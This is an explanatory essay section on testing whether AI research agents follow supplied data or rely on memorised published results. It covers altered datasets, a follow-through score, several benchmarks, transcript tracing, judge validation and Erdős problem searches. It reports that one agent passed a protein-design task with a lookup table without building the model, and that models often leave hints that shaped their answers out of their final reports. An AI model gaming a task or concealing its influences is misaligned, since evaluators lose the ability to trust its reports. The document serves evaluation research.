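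In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison with scientific laws. They altered 20 classical laws, for example by changing an exponent, and gave nine models four observations from either the real or the altered version. In one part of the test, the models saw both formulas and had to identify which had produced the observations. GPT-5.5 succeeded 95% of the time with both the real and the altered laws, while DeepSeek-V4 Flash succeeded 92% of the time with the real laws and 48% with the altered ones. The strongest models therefore followed the data whether or not the law was familiar, while weaker ones seem to have favoured the law they knew.

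In the other part, the models had to find the formula themselves. They succeeded 18 to 67% of the time with the real laws and never with the altered ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws kept the models from accepting unfamiliar ones. A simpler explanation is that success required the exact equation, and four observations may be too few to find one the model has never seen. With a classical law, the model needs much less data because it can start from memory. Before GPT-6 Astra had seen any observations, its predictions for the real laws scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

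The team also sorted the failures by cause. The most common cause for GPT-6 Astra, at 48%, was failing to recover the exact equation. An agent can therefore score low on altered data without showing persistence, which means giving the published answer when the data no longer support it. To tell whether the agent persisted, the evaluator has to look at its wrong answers.

The scoring in Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, is a good model for this. For each of 118 problems from published research, the team hid a law that added something to the published formula. An agent that found only the published formula scored 50, one that found the complete hidden law scored 100, and an unrelated answer scored 0. GPT-6 averaged 72 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59. An agent that persisted with the published formula would score 50 on a single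 problem, but so could one that discovered only part of the hidden law.

Other recent tests ask models to reason from invented premises. According to *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four other models are still far from perfect at working out what follows from such premises. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that o4-mini was nearly perfect at predicting how a stated change would affect a program, but scored below 50% when it also had to infer hidden facts from an earlier result. These tests have little bearing on independence, because a model can fail them even if it doesn't remember any published answer.

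### What to change

An evaluator can change the names, the effect or the accompanying paper, and each change tests for something different.

| Change to the voucher test | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New names for the programme, survey and variables | 0.14 | Whether the agent needs familiar names to get the answer |
| Effect shifted or reversed | For example, 0.30 or −0.05 | Whether the estimate follows the data |
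| Effect removed | About 0 | Whether the agent finds an effect that isn't there |
| Paper's text altered, data left alone | 0.14 | Whether the agent copies from the paper |

Renaming is the mildest change, but it can matter. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" affected whether a model misdescribed the function's range. If the voucher agent gets 0.14 with the real names and something quite different with new ones, the real names probably helped it recall the result or the method. The new names still have to be informative, because even a good analyst can't estimate an effect on earnings without knowing which column contains earnings.

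Reversing the effect is useful when the conclusion is a direction instead of a number, because an agent that always guesses "positive" will then be wrong. Changing the effect from 0.14 to 0.30 is less conspicuous, and a training programme could plausibly have an effect of that size. Removing the effect tests whether the agent tries one analysis after another until it finds a positive result, which it may do if it expects vouchers to work, even if it doesn't remember the paper.

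When the agent also receives the paper, the evaluator can make each possible source of the answer give a different number. Suppose the agent remembers the paper's original result, 0.14, from training. The evaluator changes the supplied paper to report 0.25 and the data to give −0.05. An agent that reports 0.14 has probably used its memory, one that reports 0.25 has probably copied the paper, and one that reports −0.05 has probably analysed the data. If the evaluator changed only the data, an answer of 0.14 could have come from memory or the paper.

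Rewriting a paper with a language model can introduce errors. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used one model to reword company transcripts and a second to check that the new versions contained no invented figures and kept the main information. The voucher paper needs the same checks, and a search for every place where the old result appears.

Varying how the text relates to what the model knows is also useful. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes information that reinforces a model's knowledge, adds to it, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. An evaluator could run the voucher test with the accurate paper, the altered paper and an unrelated paper of similar length. If the unrelated paper changes the agent's estimate as much as the altered one does, the extra reading probably caused the change, not the false result.

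### Building altered data that an analyst would believe

Altered data need a known correct answer, and they have to look like data that someone could really have collected. Satisfying the first requirement is easy in a linear regression. Let *y* be a person's earnings and let *T* be 1 for people who got a voucher and 0 for everyone else. The evaluator adds the same amount *c* to the earnings of everyone with a voucher:

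*y*′ = *y* + *cT*

The estimated effect of the vouchers then changes by exactly *c*, whatever other variables the regression includes, and its standard error stays the same. To move the effect from 0.14 to −0.05, the evaluator subtracts 0.19 SD from the earnings of everyone with a voucher. If the economist's code recalculates the standard deviation from the data, the result will differ slightly, so the evaluator should run the code on the altered file and use its output as the correct answer.

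However, the altered earnings may not look real. Voucher holders who had no job now have negative earnings, and those who reported round figures such as 1,500 now have figures such as 1,387, while people without vouchers still have round figures. An agent that plots the data would notice this.

One solution is to rearrange real values instead of creating new ones. The evaluator can pair people of similar age, sex and region, one with a voucher and one without, and swap the voucher status in some of the pairs. Swapping pairs where the person with the voucher earns more lowers the estimated effect, and every earnings figure is still one that somebody reported. Swapping half of the pairs at random should bring the effect close to zero. Chance will still move the estimate by about one standard error, or 0.037, so the evaluator again has to run the code to get the correct answer.

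Related columns must also agree. Wang and Liu kept the structure of their database and all its identifiers, replaced values only with other valid values, and changed linked fields together, such as a country's name and its code. They changed numbers and dates slightly, keeping them plausible. In the voucher survey, the evaluator may have to update hourly pay, tax and benefits to match the new earnings, along with any averages printed in the codebook. Swapping voucher status requires fewer repairs, but the evaluator must still change fields such as the date the person received the voucher.

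If the data are measurements from an experiment, a simulator may be needed instead. Huang and colleagues had several AI agents propose changes to a published formula, and screened the proposals for scientific validity. They fitted the chosen formula to the real data to give it realistic coefficients. They then calculated how far each real measurement fell from the fitted curve and removed local trends from these errors. The simulator generated readings from the fitted formula and added errors drawn from measurements taken under similar conditions. The agent therefore received realistically noisy readings from a law the team knew exactly.

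Before using an altered file, the evaluator should check that the published answer is clearly wrong for it. Zhao and colleagues tested each real law on data from its altered counterpart and each altered law on data from the real one, and all of them failed. In the voucher survey, an altered effect of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.037 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.02. This excludes the published effect of 0.14, so an agent can't reasonably claim that the altered data support it.

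The evaluator can then show the original and altered files, unlabelled, to an economist or a model that isn't part of the test, and ask which one is real. If they can tell, the agent may be able to as well. The agent must also have no access to the original survey, since it could download the survey and compare it with the altered file.

It is best to change one thing at a time and keep an unaltered control. If the voucher file has a new effect, new names and a new age distribution, any of them could have caused a wrong answer. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a simulated room where balls obey ordinary physics, then other scenes that each change a single law.

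### The follow-through score

An agent's estimate may move only part of the way towards the new answer. A *follow-through score* measures how far it moves:

follow-through = (change in the agent's estimate) ÷ (change in the correct answer)

A score of 1 means the estimate moved as much as the correct answer did, 0 means it didn't move, and a negative score means it moved in the wrong direction.

Suppose the correct effect in a study is 0.40, and the evaluator alters the data so that it becomes −0.10. The agent reports 0.40 with the original data and 0.35 with the altered data. The correct answer changed by −0.50 and the agent's estimate by −0.05, so

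follow-through = −0.05 ÷ −0.50 = 0.1.

This is close to pure persistence. The agent got the original study exactly right, and nothing in that result would have warned the evaluator.

The score is based on changes in the estimate so that harmless differences in method cancel out. An agent that uses a slightly different sample might report 0.36 with the original data and −0.14 with the altered data. Neither estimate equals the correct answer, but the follow-through is 1. For the same reason, a high score doesn't mean that the agent's analysis is good, so the evaluator should always report both estimates with the score.

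Random variation between runs can distort the score, especially when the alteration is small. If an agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, a score based on one run with each file has a standard error of 0.14 when the correct answer moves by 0.50. In the voucher test, the correct answer moves by only 0.19, so the standard error is 0.37, which is too large for the score to be useful. Ten runs with each file would reduce it to about 0.12.

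The evaluator also needs to look at the individual runs. If half of the voucher agent's runs report −0.05 and half report 0.14, the average follow-through is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if every run reports 0.045. In the first case, the agent sometimes uses the data and sometimes its memory, while in the second it may be averaging the two.

A more thorough test uses several altered files, with correct effects of, say, −0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35. The evaluator plots the agent's estimates against the correct answers and fits a straight line. The slope of this line is the follow-through score. The plot may show that the agent follows small changes but reports the published figure when the data become too surprising.

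### TwinLab-Bench

The most realistic test of this kind so far is *TwinLab-Bench*, which Yang Wan and Linchao Zhu of Zhejiang University released in November 2026. Its 52 tasks come from physics, chemistry, biology, engineering and other laboratories, and 49 are each adapted directly from a single laboratory's records. For each task, Wan and Zhu cut the record off before the laboratory had the answer, at a point they call the handoff. The agent receives the notebooks, raw data and provisional conclusions from before the handoff, then designs its own experiments within a budget and writes a report.

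A second AI agent simulates the laboratory. It answers each request with either a reading from the full record or the output of a calculator that Wan and Zhu programmed from the laboratory's data. A third agent grades the report against what the laboratory eventually found.

In one task, for example, a test for sugar in oyster tissue gives readings that are about 30% too low because a step that should transfer one microlitre of the sample delivers only about 70% of that amount. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out and never tested the transfer. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45 out of 100 across the tasks.

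Wan and Zhu tested whether conclusions depend on the readings by changing the true state of the laboratory without changing a word of the handoff. In the oyster task, for example, the transfer might become accurate and the calibration faulty. An agent would start with the same notebooks but get different results from its experiments. For each new state, they used a cause that the literature documents for the same kind of problem, and they confirmed that an expert's sequence of experiments would still pass the task.

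The test used 11 altered states. In one, the agent never ran an experiment that touched the changed part, so its conclusion couldn't count either way. In 8 of the other 10, its conclusion followed the new state. In the remaining two, it followed the new state only in direction or reached a consistent conclusion without verifying it, so neither clearly shows the agent keeping the original conclusion. The agent never mentioned the study behind the task in any run.

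Ten states are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If each state had the same chance of success, 8 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Closed-book probes also gave good evidence that the ordinary scores don't come from memory. Opus 5.5 named the source of 9 of the 52 tasks but recalled no conclusions, and it worked out the answer without data for only 2 tasks. Fable 5.2 recalled one conclusion. Recognising the source didn't seem to help either, since Opus 5.5 averaged 43.3 on the tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on those whose source it didn't recognise. But this also makes the altered states an easy test of persistence, because an agent can't fall back on a published conclusion it doesn't know. The result might be different for a famous finding.

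Wan and Zhu also gave agents a budget of zero on the 33 tasks whose decisive data weren't in the handoff, so the agents had only the handoff and their own knowledge. Neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any of these tasks. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed 6, and 28 were passed by at least one agent.

The zero-budget result is not decisive, because the grading gives credit for evidence obtained during the run as well as for the conclusion. A run scores zero if it misses full credit on any essential item, so when one of those items requires evidence, an agent without experiments would fail even if it recalled the right answer. Scoring the conclusions separately would show how often the agents gave the right answer but couldn't support it.

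Another limit is that many readings don't come straight from the record. In the main evaluation, 53% were looked up in the record and 23% came from calculators based on the same laboratory's data. The altered states rely on the calculators even more, because Wan and Zhu created them by changing the calculators. When they hid some real measurements from three tasks and rebuilt the calculators without them, the typical error was 0.7% for conditions between recorded ones and 2.5% for conditions outside the recorded range. The readings are realistic near the recorded conditions, but a changed laboratory might differ from the original in ways the calculators leave out.

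### When new data disagree with a paper

An evaluator can sometimes have the agent analyse real data that contradict a published paper, instead of changing the data, because replications often fail to find the original result.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) contains 39 social-science studies that human teams had tried to replicate. Before seeing the results, each team set criteria for success, such as a statistically significant effect in the original direction. According to the benchmark's description, 20 studies met their criteria and 19 didn't. An agent reads the original paper, plans a replication, analyses the new data and decides whether the claim held up. The Center for Open Science, which leads the project, included failed replications so that agents have to recognise when a result doesn't hold.

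GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 30 of the 39 studies, or 77%. GPT-5-mini agreed on 19, which is no better than answering "replicated" every time. Both are now old models.

The overall figures don't reveal persistence, which would appear as agents wrongly declaring failed replications successful. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results separately for failed and successful replications, but GPT-5's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with 16 correct out of 18 in one group and 14 out of 21 in the other. (These group sizes differ slightly from the stated 20 and 19.) The published scores don't show which group is which. If the group of 21 contains the failed replications, GPT-5 got a third of them wrong, which could be a sign of persistence. If it contains the successful ones, GPT-5 was better at recognising failures than successes.

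Even with a breakdown by group, each run would need checking, because agents also make ordinary mistakes. In one run, an agent translating a program from R to Python loaded "data_clean.rds" instead of "data_clean_5pct.rds". Both files existed, so the program ran without an error and led to the wrong verdict.

Real replications avoid the problem of artificial-looking data, but the evaluator can't choose the size of the change, and the model may have read about the failed replication in training. An agent that remembers both studies could give the right verdict without analysing the data. The best cases are therefore replications whose results are unpublished or came out after the model's training cutoff.

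### Other explanations for the result

Suppose the voucher agent receives the survey with an effect of −0.05 and reports 0.14, or refuses to draw a conclusion. It may be distrusting the data for a good reason. An economist who knew that training programmes usually help a little would also check for a coding error before reporting that this one had reduced earnings.

The agent might combine the new data with what it already knows. If it gives the published 0.14 and the new −0.05 equal weight because their standard errors are the same, it will report 0.045. Its follow-through is then 0.5, even though it remembered the paper and analysed the data correctly. The evaluator can avoid this by asking separately what effect this file shows and what the agent believes about vouchers in general, and scoring only the first answer.

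Extra versions of the test help distinguish a model that remembers the published result from one that distrusts the altered data. In one, the evaluator presents the altered survey as a study of an invented programme, so the model has no published result to recall. In another, the evaluator changes the effect to 0.30, which differs from the paper's result but is not suspicious.

| Version of the test | Agent that uses the data | Agent that remembers the paper | Agent that distrusts negative effects |
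|---|---|---|---|
| Original survey | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Effect of −0.05, real names | −0.05 | 0.14 | Questions the data |
| Effect of −0.05, invented programme | −0.05 | −0.05 | Questions the data |
| Effect of 0.30, real names | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

A real agent can both remember the paper and distrust the data. But if an agent accepts −0.05 for the invented programme and insists on 0.14 for the real one, general caution can't explain the difference.

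An agent may also notice that it is being tested. It might then follow the data more carefully than usual, which would make its follow-through score too high. Or it might decide that the file is corrupt and give the published answer instead. After each run, with either the altered or the original file, the evaluator can ask the agent whether the data seemed altered. If the agent says yes in 30% of the altered runs and 28% of the original ones, it probably can't tell the difference. If it says yes much more often for the altered file, the alteration needs to be less noticeable.

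The question should come after the run, because asking an agent to look for problems can change how it treats the evidence. In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu told Opus 5.5 to search for flaws in four simulated laboratories. Of the 39 flaws it claimed to find, 13 were real, 15 were false alarms, and 11 were acceptable limits of the simulation. On two of the four tasks, one of the flaws it recorded was the evidence meant to settle the task's question.

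The evaluator can also run a separate version, telling the agent at the start that the data are fictional and that it should analyse them as they are. Wu and colleagues used a similar comprehension check. An agent that scores 0.1 normally and 1 with this instruction can do the analysis, so its low score must come from memory or distrust. If it scores 0.1 both times, it may be unable to do the analysis, or it may be unable to set the remembered answer aside. Running the agent on the invented programme will help show which.

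A high follow-through score can mislead too, because an agent may remember the expert's method and still calculate the result from the data. Suppose it recalls that the economist dropped everyone over 57, does the same with the altered survey and reports −0.05. Its follow-through is 1 and its conclusion depends on the data, but its method isn't independent of the economist's.

The evaluator can detect a remembered method by changing the facts that justified it. Suppose the economist excluded people over 57 because people in the survey could draw a pension at 58. The evaluator adds five years to everyone's age and changes the pension age in the codebook to 63. An agent that works out the exclusion for itself should drop people over 62. If it still drops everyone over 57, it has probably remembered the economist's rule, even though it calculated the effect correctly.

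## Examining the agent's reasoning and code

Altering the survey shows whether an agent's estimates follow the data, but requires new runs and doesn't explain what happened in an earlier run. In the invented log of the voucher test, the agent estimated an effect of 0.11, dropped everyone over 57 and then got 0.14. To find out why the agent chose that age, the evaluator has to read the *transcript*, the full record of the run, which includes the agent's messages, stated reasoning, tool calls, code and outputs.

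### Tracing the answer back to a computation

The evaluator can start with the final answer and work backwards. If the agent calculated an answer of 0.14, one of its commands printed that number, and the transcript shows which script and data file the command used. The evaluator then reruns the script in a folder that contains only the supplied data. If the script fails or contains 0.14 as a constant, the number came from somewhere else.

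Tracing can catch failures that tests for recall miss. One task in *ReproBAIT* was to train a model that generates new protein structures, like the published tool RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90 to 105% of the original tool's score in its six runs, but it never trained such a model. Its program returned structures from a lookup table, and 86 to 98% of them were nearly identical to entries in a public archive. A judge model found no sign of recall in any of the six runs, and practically none of the code matched the original, because the agent had avoided building the tool.

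Computing time is easy to check and can be a warning sign. Judging by the reported costs, these runs used about 1.4 hours of GPU time on average, compared with almost 12 for Claude Opus 5 on the same task. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also quick on tasks that it did properly, so a short run is only a reason to look more closely.

The evaluator also compares where the conclusion first appears in the transcript with where the agent first produced evidence for it. An early hypothesis is normal, but a prediction as specific as "the effect should be about 0.14" is suspicious if the agent writes it before running a regression.

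An agent can also stop its analysis when a result matches a figure it remembers. Suppose the voucher agent ran 12 regressions, with estimates from 0.04 to 0.19, and reported the one that gave 0.14. The script for that regression would run without errors, so the evaluator also needs a list of all 12 and the agent's stated reason for preferring that one. If there is no reason, something other than the data led the agent to choose 0.14.

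### Screening for details that no file contains

The age limit of 57 would be suspicious even if the agent had never reported 0.14, because nothing it had read mentioned that age. Finding such details by hand in a long transcript is slow, so *ReproBAIT* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to label each run as showing clear, suggestive or no evidence of recall. A clear case required several accurate details that weren't obvious. The judge had to ignore standard programming choices, mentions of the tool's name, and facts from the supplied papers and data.

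Among the 72 runs, all 7 clear cases and 10 of the 17 suggestive ones involved ProteinMPNN, a widely reimplemented 2022 tool for designing protein sequences. The other 7 suggestive cases all came from one agent, Qwen3.8-2.4T. Three of them involved a tool whose code has never been public, and in those runs the agent had the full paper. Some of these may be false alarms.

If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of clean runs, it would mistakenly flag about two or three of each tool's 24 runs. False alarms could therefore explain nearly all of the 4 runs it flagged for RFdiffusion3 and the 3 for the tool without public code, but they can't plausibly explain the 17 it flagged for ProteinMPNN.

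For ProteinMPNN, the judge often disagreed with *ReproBAIT*'s code comparison, which measured how much of an agent's code matched the original for at least 25 tokens in a row:

| Agent | Abstract only: runs flagged | Abstract only: matching code | Full paper: runs flagged | Full paper: matching code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 3 | 6.3% | 2 of 3 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 3 | 0.0% | 2 of 3 | 0.2% |
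| Kimi K3 | 2 of 3 | 0.1% | 3 of 3 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2 of 3 | 0.0% | 3 of 3 | 0.2% |

The judge flagged five of Qwen's six runs, yet almost none of Qwen's code matched. An agent can remember an unusual training setting and write its own code around it. The judge may notice this, but the code comparison can't detect it. The comparison also misses functions that an agent reproduces from memory with small changes. If the agent renames a variable every 20 tokens, for example, no sequence of 25 tokens will match.

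An agent's code can also match the original without the agent recalling it. The agents received the ProteinMPNN data in the original file layout, so a program that loads those files will tend to resemble the original loader. Opus 5 had less matching code with the full paper than without it, possibly because, in the published example prompts, only the version with the paper explicitly forbade copying source code from other repositories. With three runs in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

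The evaluator can improve the comparison by replacing every variable name with the same placeholder before looking for matches, and by discarding passages that also occur in unrelated projects. The evaluator could also measure how much code matches when recall is impossible by using a model trained before the tool came out, if one is capable enough to do the task.

### Checking the judge

*ReproBAIT* acknowledges that its judge was a weaker model reading long transcripts from stronger ones, and that it could both raise false alarms and miss real cases. One safeguard is to make the judge quote the passage behind each label. A program can confirm that the quotation is in the transcript, and a person can then search the supplied files for the detail in the quotation. If the detail is in the paper that the agent received, the flag is a false alarm.

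People should also label a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues did this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) for a model that labelled the steps in agents' reasoning. On 25 transcripts, two people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, and people agreed with the model 95.7% of the time.

High agreement means less when what is being judged is rare. In *ReproBAIT*, a judge that never used the label "clear" would have agreed with the actual judge about that label in 65 of 72 runs, or 90%, while missing every clear case. Counting missed cases and false alarms separately is more informative. The evaluator can measure both by inserting a remembered detail into some clean transcripts, leaving others unchanged, and checking which ones the judge flags.

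Trying another judge shows how much the result depends on the judging method. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often models acknowledge a hint that influenced their answer. The rate was 69.7% with a judge based on Claude Sonnet and 82.6% with a combination of keyword rules and another model. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

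### The shared-error test

An agent that repeats the expert's mistake or arbitrary choice is more likely to have copied the expert than one that only matches a correct result, because many independent analysts can reach the correct result from the evidence.

How much more likely depends on the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the match if the agent copied) ÷ (chance of the match if it worked independently)

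Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the voucher agent copied from the economist. The odds of copying are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Suppose also that the economist published separate effects for men and for the northern region. The effect for men is correct. The effect for the north is wrong because the survey recorded monthly earnings there instead of annual ones, and the economist forgot to convert them. The table uses invented probabilities.

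| What the agent has in common with the economist | Chance if it copied | Chance if independent | Likelihood ratio | New chance that it copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct effect for men | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 36% |
| The age limit of 57 | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% |
| The wrong effect for the north | 60% | 1% | 60 | 94% |

Matching the correct effect is hardly evidence of copying, because an independent agent would often find it too. Matching the wrong effect is much stronger evidence, even though an agent that copies is less likely to reproduce the wrong effect than the correct one.

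The test depends mostly on the third column. If the codebook mentions monthly earnings only in a footnote, the economist's mistake is easy to make, and perhaps 30% of independent analysts would make it. The likelihood ratio then falls to 2, and the chance that the agent copied rises only from 20% to 33%.

The evaluator can estimate this rate by giving the same data to people who haven't read the paper, or to a model trained before it appeared. If none of 100 independent analyses contains the mistake, the true rate is probably below about 3%. The likelihood ratio is then at least 20, which raises the chance of copying to 83% or more.

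The evaluator may combine several matches by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if one match doesn't cause another. An agent that drops everyone over 57 will also end up with the economist's 3,412 people, so the matching sample size adds no further evidence. An agent that avoids the mistake may still have copied. With the figures in the table, a correct effect for the north would lower the chance of copying from 20% to about 9%.

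Published errors can help show whether an agent copied a result. For example, the immigration study that Alizadeh and colleagues used has two significance stars where there should be one. An agent that calculates the significance will report one star, so reporting two would suggest that it took the marker from the paper. This wouldn't show whether the agent remembered the marker, found it online or read it in a supplied file, but the retrieval log can help determine that.

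### Right answers without scientific reasoning

An agent that copies nothing may still reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, coding agents tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 4 of 8 runs with two other models, they used incorrect reasoning to reach results that looked correct. That reasoning failed when the conditions changed.

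Ríos-García and colleagues looked for this problem on a much larger scale, in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, had a fairly clear procedure. Others, such as identifying the metals dissolved in an unknown solution, required the agent to form and test hypotheses. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each point in a sample of transcripts where an agent stated or tested a hypothesis, gathered or judged evidence, changed its view, or committed to a conclusion. It then linked related steps. For example, evidence counted as ignored if no later step referred to it.

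The team found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the transcripts and made claims they never tested in 53%. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%. Kevin Jablonka, who co-wrote the study, told Science News (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*) that scientists typically can't trust a result unless they also trust the process behind it.

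These figures are good evidence that a correct answer doesn't imply careful reasoning, but weaker evidence about how badly agents reason. A long transcript counts as having ignored evidence even if the agent overlooked only one minor result, and the study doesn't give a rate for human scientists, whose notebooks surely contain unused measurements. The agents' rate was highest, at 82%, in the tasks with a clear procedure, where they performed best. Ignoring a result is often harmless when the next step doesn't depend on it.

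The models are also out of date, so current agents may do better. The study concludes that the process behind these agents' results can't justify them, which goes too far for a result that someone else can check. If the voucher agent ignored a side analysis but ran the right regression, an economist can rerun the regression and rely on the estimate. An evaluator should pay most attention to ignored evidence that could have changed the answer. In the voucher run, that evidence is the 0.11 estimate, which the agent obtained but left out of its conclusion.

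### How far to trust the stated reasoning

Code and outputs record what the agent ran. Its stated reasoning is a less direct record, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Researchers test for this by asking a model a question, then adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

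*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) did this with models that write out their reasoning before a final answer. In 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the answer, the hint came up in:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint about 88% of the time, but the final answer mentioned it only 33% of the time. *Lie to Me* found even larger gaps for some models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hints in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. These counts came from keyword searches, so a passing mention could count as an acknowledgement.

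So an evaluator who reads only the agent's final report will miss most of the admissions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent used a hint, and that an agent that didn't use it would never mention it. If the final report doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the agent used it falls only to 40%. If the full reasoning doesn't mention it either, the chance falls to about 11%.

That 11% is too optimistic for recall. The hints were sentences in the prompt, which a model can easily quote, but it may recall a result without its source. Haklay and colleagues' agent, for example, never mentioned recognising a task whose published answer its model could recite. The hint experiments also used short questions with the full reasoning visible, and companies often publish less than that. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI released some of its mathematical results in October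 with abridged summaries of the model's reasoning, which don't allow anyone to replay the discovery.

Asking the agent afterwards how it reached its answer is even less reliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as one about avoiding any mention of Lincoln. The insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them when asked to explain those answers. When the inserted reasoning was extreme and had obviously changed the answer, Qwen3-235B disclosed it 17.9% of the time.

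The same experiment also shows that what a model writes in its reasoning can determine its answer, so the reasoning is worth reading. During a long analysis, the agent has to keep track of its plans and intermediate results, and it writes many of them in its reasoning. The reasoning can therefore show why the agent rejected one sample and chose another, which the code alone does not.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model might work through a real argument that affects its answer and leave out that a professor's opinion prompted it. The experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, so they provide little direct evidence about research agents. But the point applies to the voucher test, where an agent that never mentions the economist may still have given its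 true reason for excluding people over 57.

An agent's admission that it remembers the published study deserves much more weight than its silence on the matter. If the agent writes "I recall that the published study used people up to 57", the evaluator has found the source of the age limit. If it gives a reason instead, such as the pension age, the evaluator can check whether the codebook supports that reason and whether the agent had read the codebook before setting the limit.

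### Searching for an earlier source

When an agent solves a problem that seems to be open, the evaluator has no known expert answer to compare with the transcript and has to find out whether one exists. Mathematicians have often done this with the problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom has collected more than a thousand of these problems on a website.

An Erdős problem marked "open" may have been solved decades ago. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten that turned out to have published solutions. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős himself had solved it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

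Google DeepMind had the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the company gave its research agent, Aletheia, 700 Erdős problems marked open. People graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. For five of the 13, Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature. It had produced the other eight itself, but people then found earlier solutions to four of those.

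The team at one point thought that nine solutions were new. By the time they published, they had searched further, consulted outside experts and reduced the count to four. They dropped each of the others because it was already in the literature, not because of an error in the mathematics. They describe this search as the longest and hardest part of the project, and their count of new solutions as an upper bound.

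Feng and colleagues classed the four solutions with earlier counterparts as independent rediscoveries, after scanning Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it hadn't taken them directly from the published versions. They acknowledge that the logs can't rule out that Aletheia drew on something it learned in training or picked up through an intermediate source. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces what it learned in training without credit. Proof-checking software can't detect it, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

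An earlier solution doesn't prove that the agent copied it. Many of these problems turned out to be easy, and two people can find the same short argument. In one case, Aletheia and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and another system found the same simple counterexample. Their agreement doesn't confirm that the answer is easy to find independently, because the problem was a variant of a 2012 Chinese selection contest problem that could have been in both models' training data.

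The details of a citation can help show whether an agent had the source open or was recalling it. For another problem, Aletheia relied on a theorem that it attributed to a 1992 paper. The team couldn't find the theorem there, and a similar one in a 1998 paper has different exponents. An agent with the 1998 paper open would probably have copied the exponents correctly, so the error looks more like imperfect recall.

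A search can also find the method without finding the result. Soon after Christmas, Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728. The answer appears to be new, but it was probably reached by a known method. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum user who had often found earlier solutions looked for one and found none, though it notes that nobody can prove that none exists. However, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that people had found similar results with similar proofs, and Feng and colleagues think the solution drew on earlier work by Carl Pomerance.

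In January 2026, Tao observed that the solutions AI had found entirely on its own were short and mostly used standard techniques. That soon changed with problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. People had begun by restating the problem in terms of probability, but Nature reported that GPT solved it in its original form. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026), Tao said that the work had revealed a new way to think about large numbers.

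In May, an OpenAI model used tools from a distant field to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had generally believed since 1946. A forgotten earlier solution is much less likely here than for an obscure problem, because many experts had worked on the question and a disproof would have surprised them.

If the evaluator suspects that the agent relied on a particular source, a new run without it can test whether the agent needed it. *Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function* (2026) reports such a run. Claude Fable 5.1 had improved on a known bound after being given excerpts from an older paper and from a recent AI-generated preprint. When asked for an improvement in a fresh session with only the older paper, the model again found one of about the same size.

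This is reasonable evidence that the model didn't need the preprint, but it doesn't show that the preprint had no influence on the original proof. Asking for an improvement also told the model that one was worth looking for, which is useful to know about an open problem.

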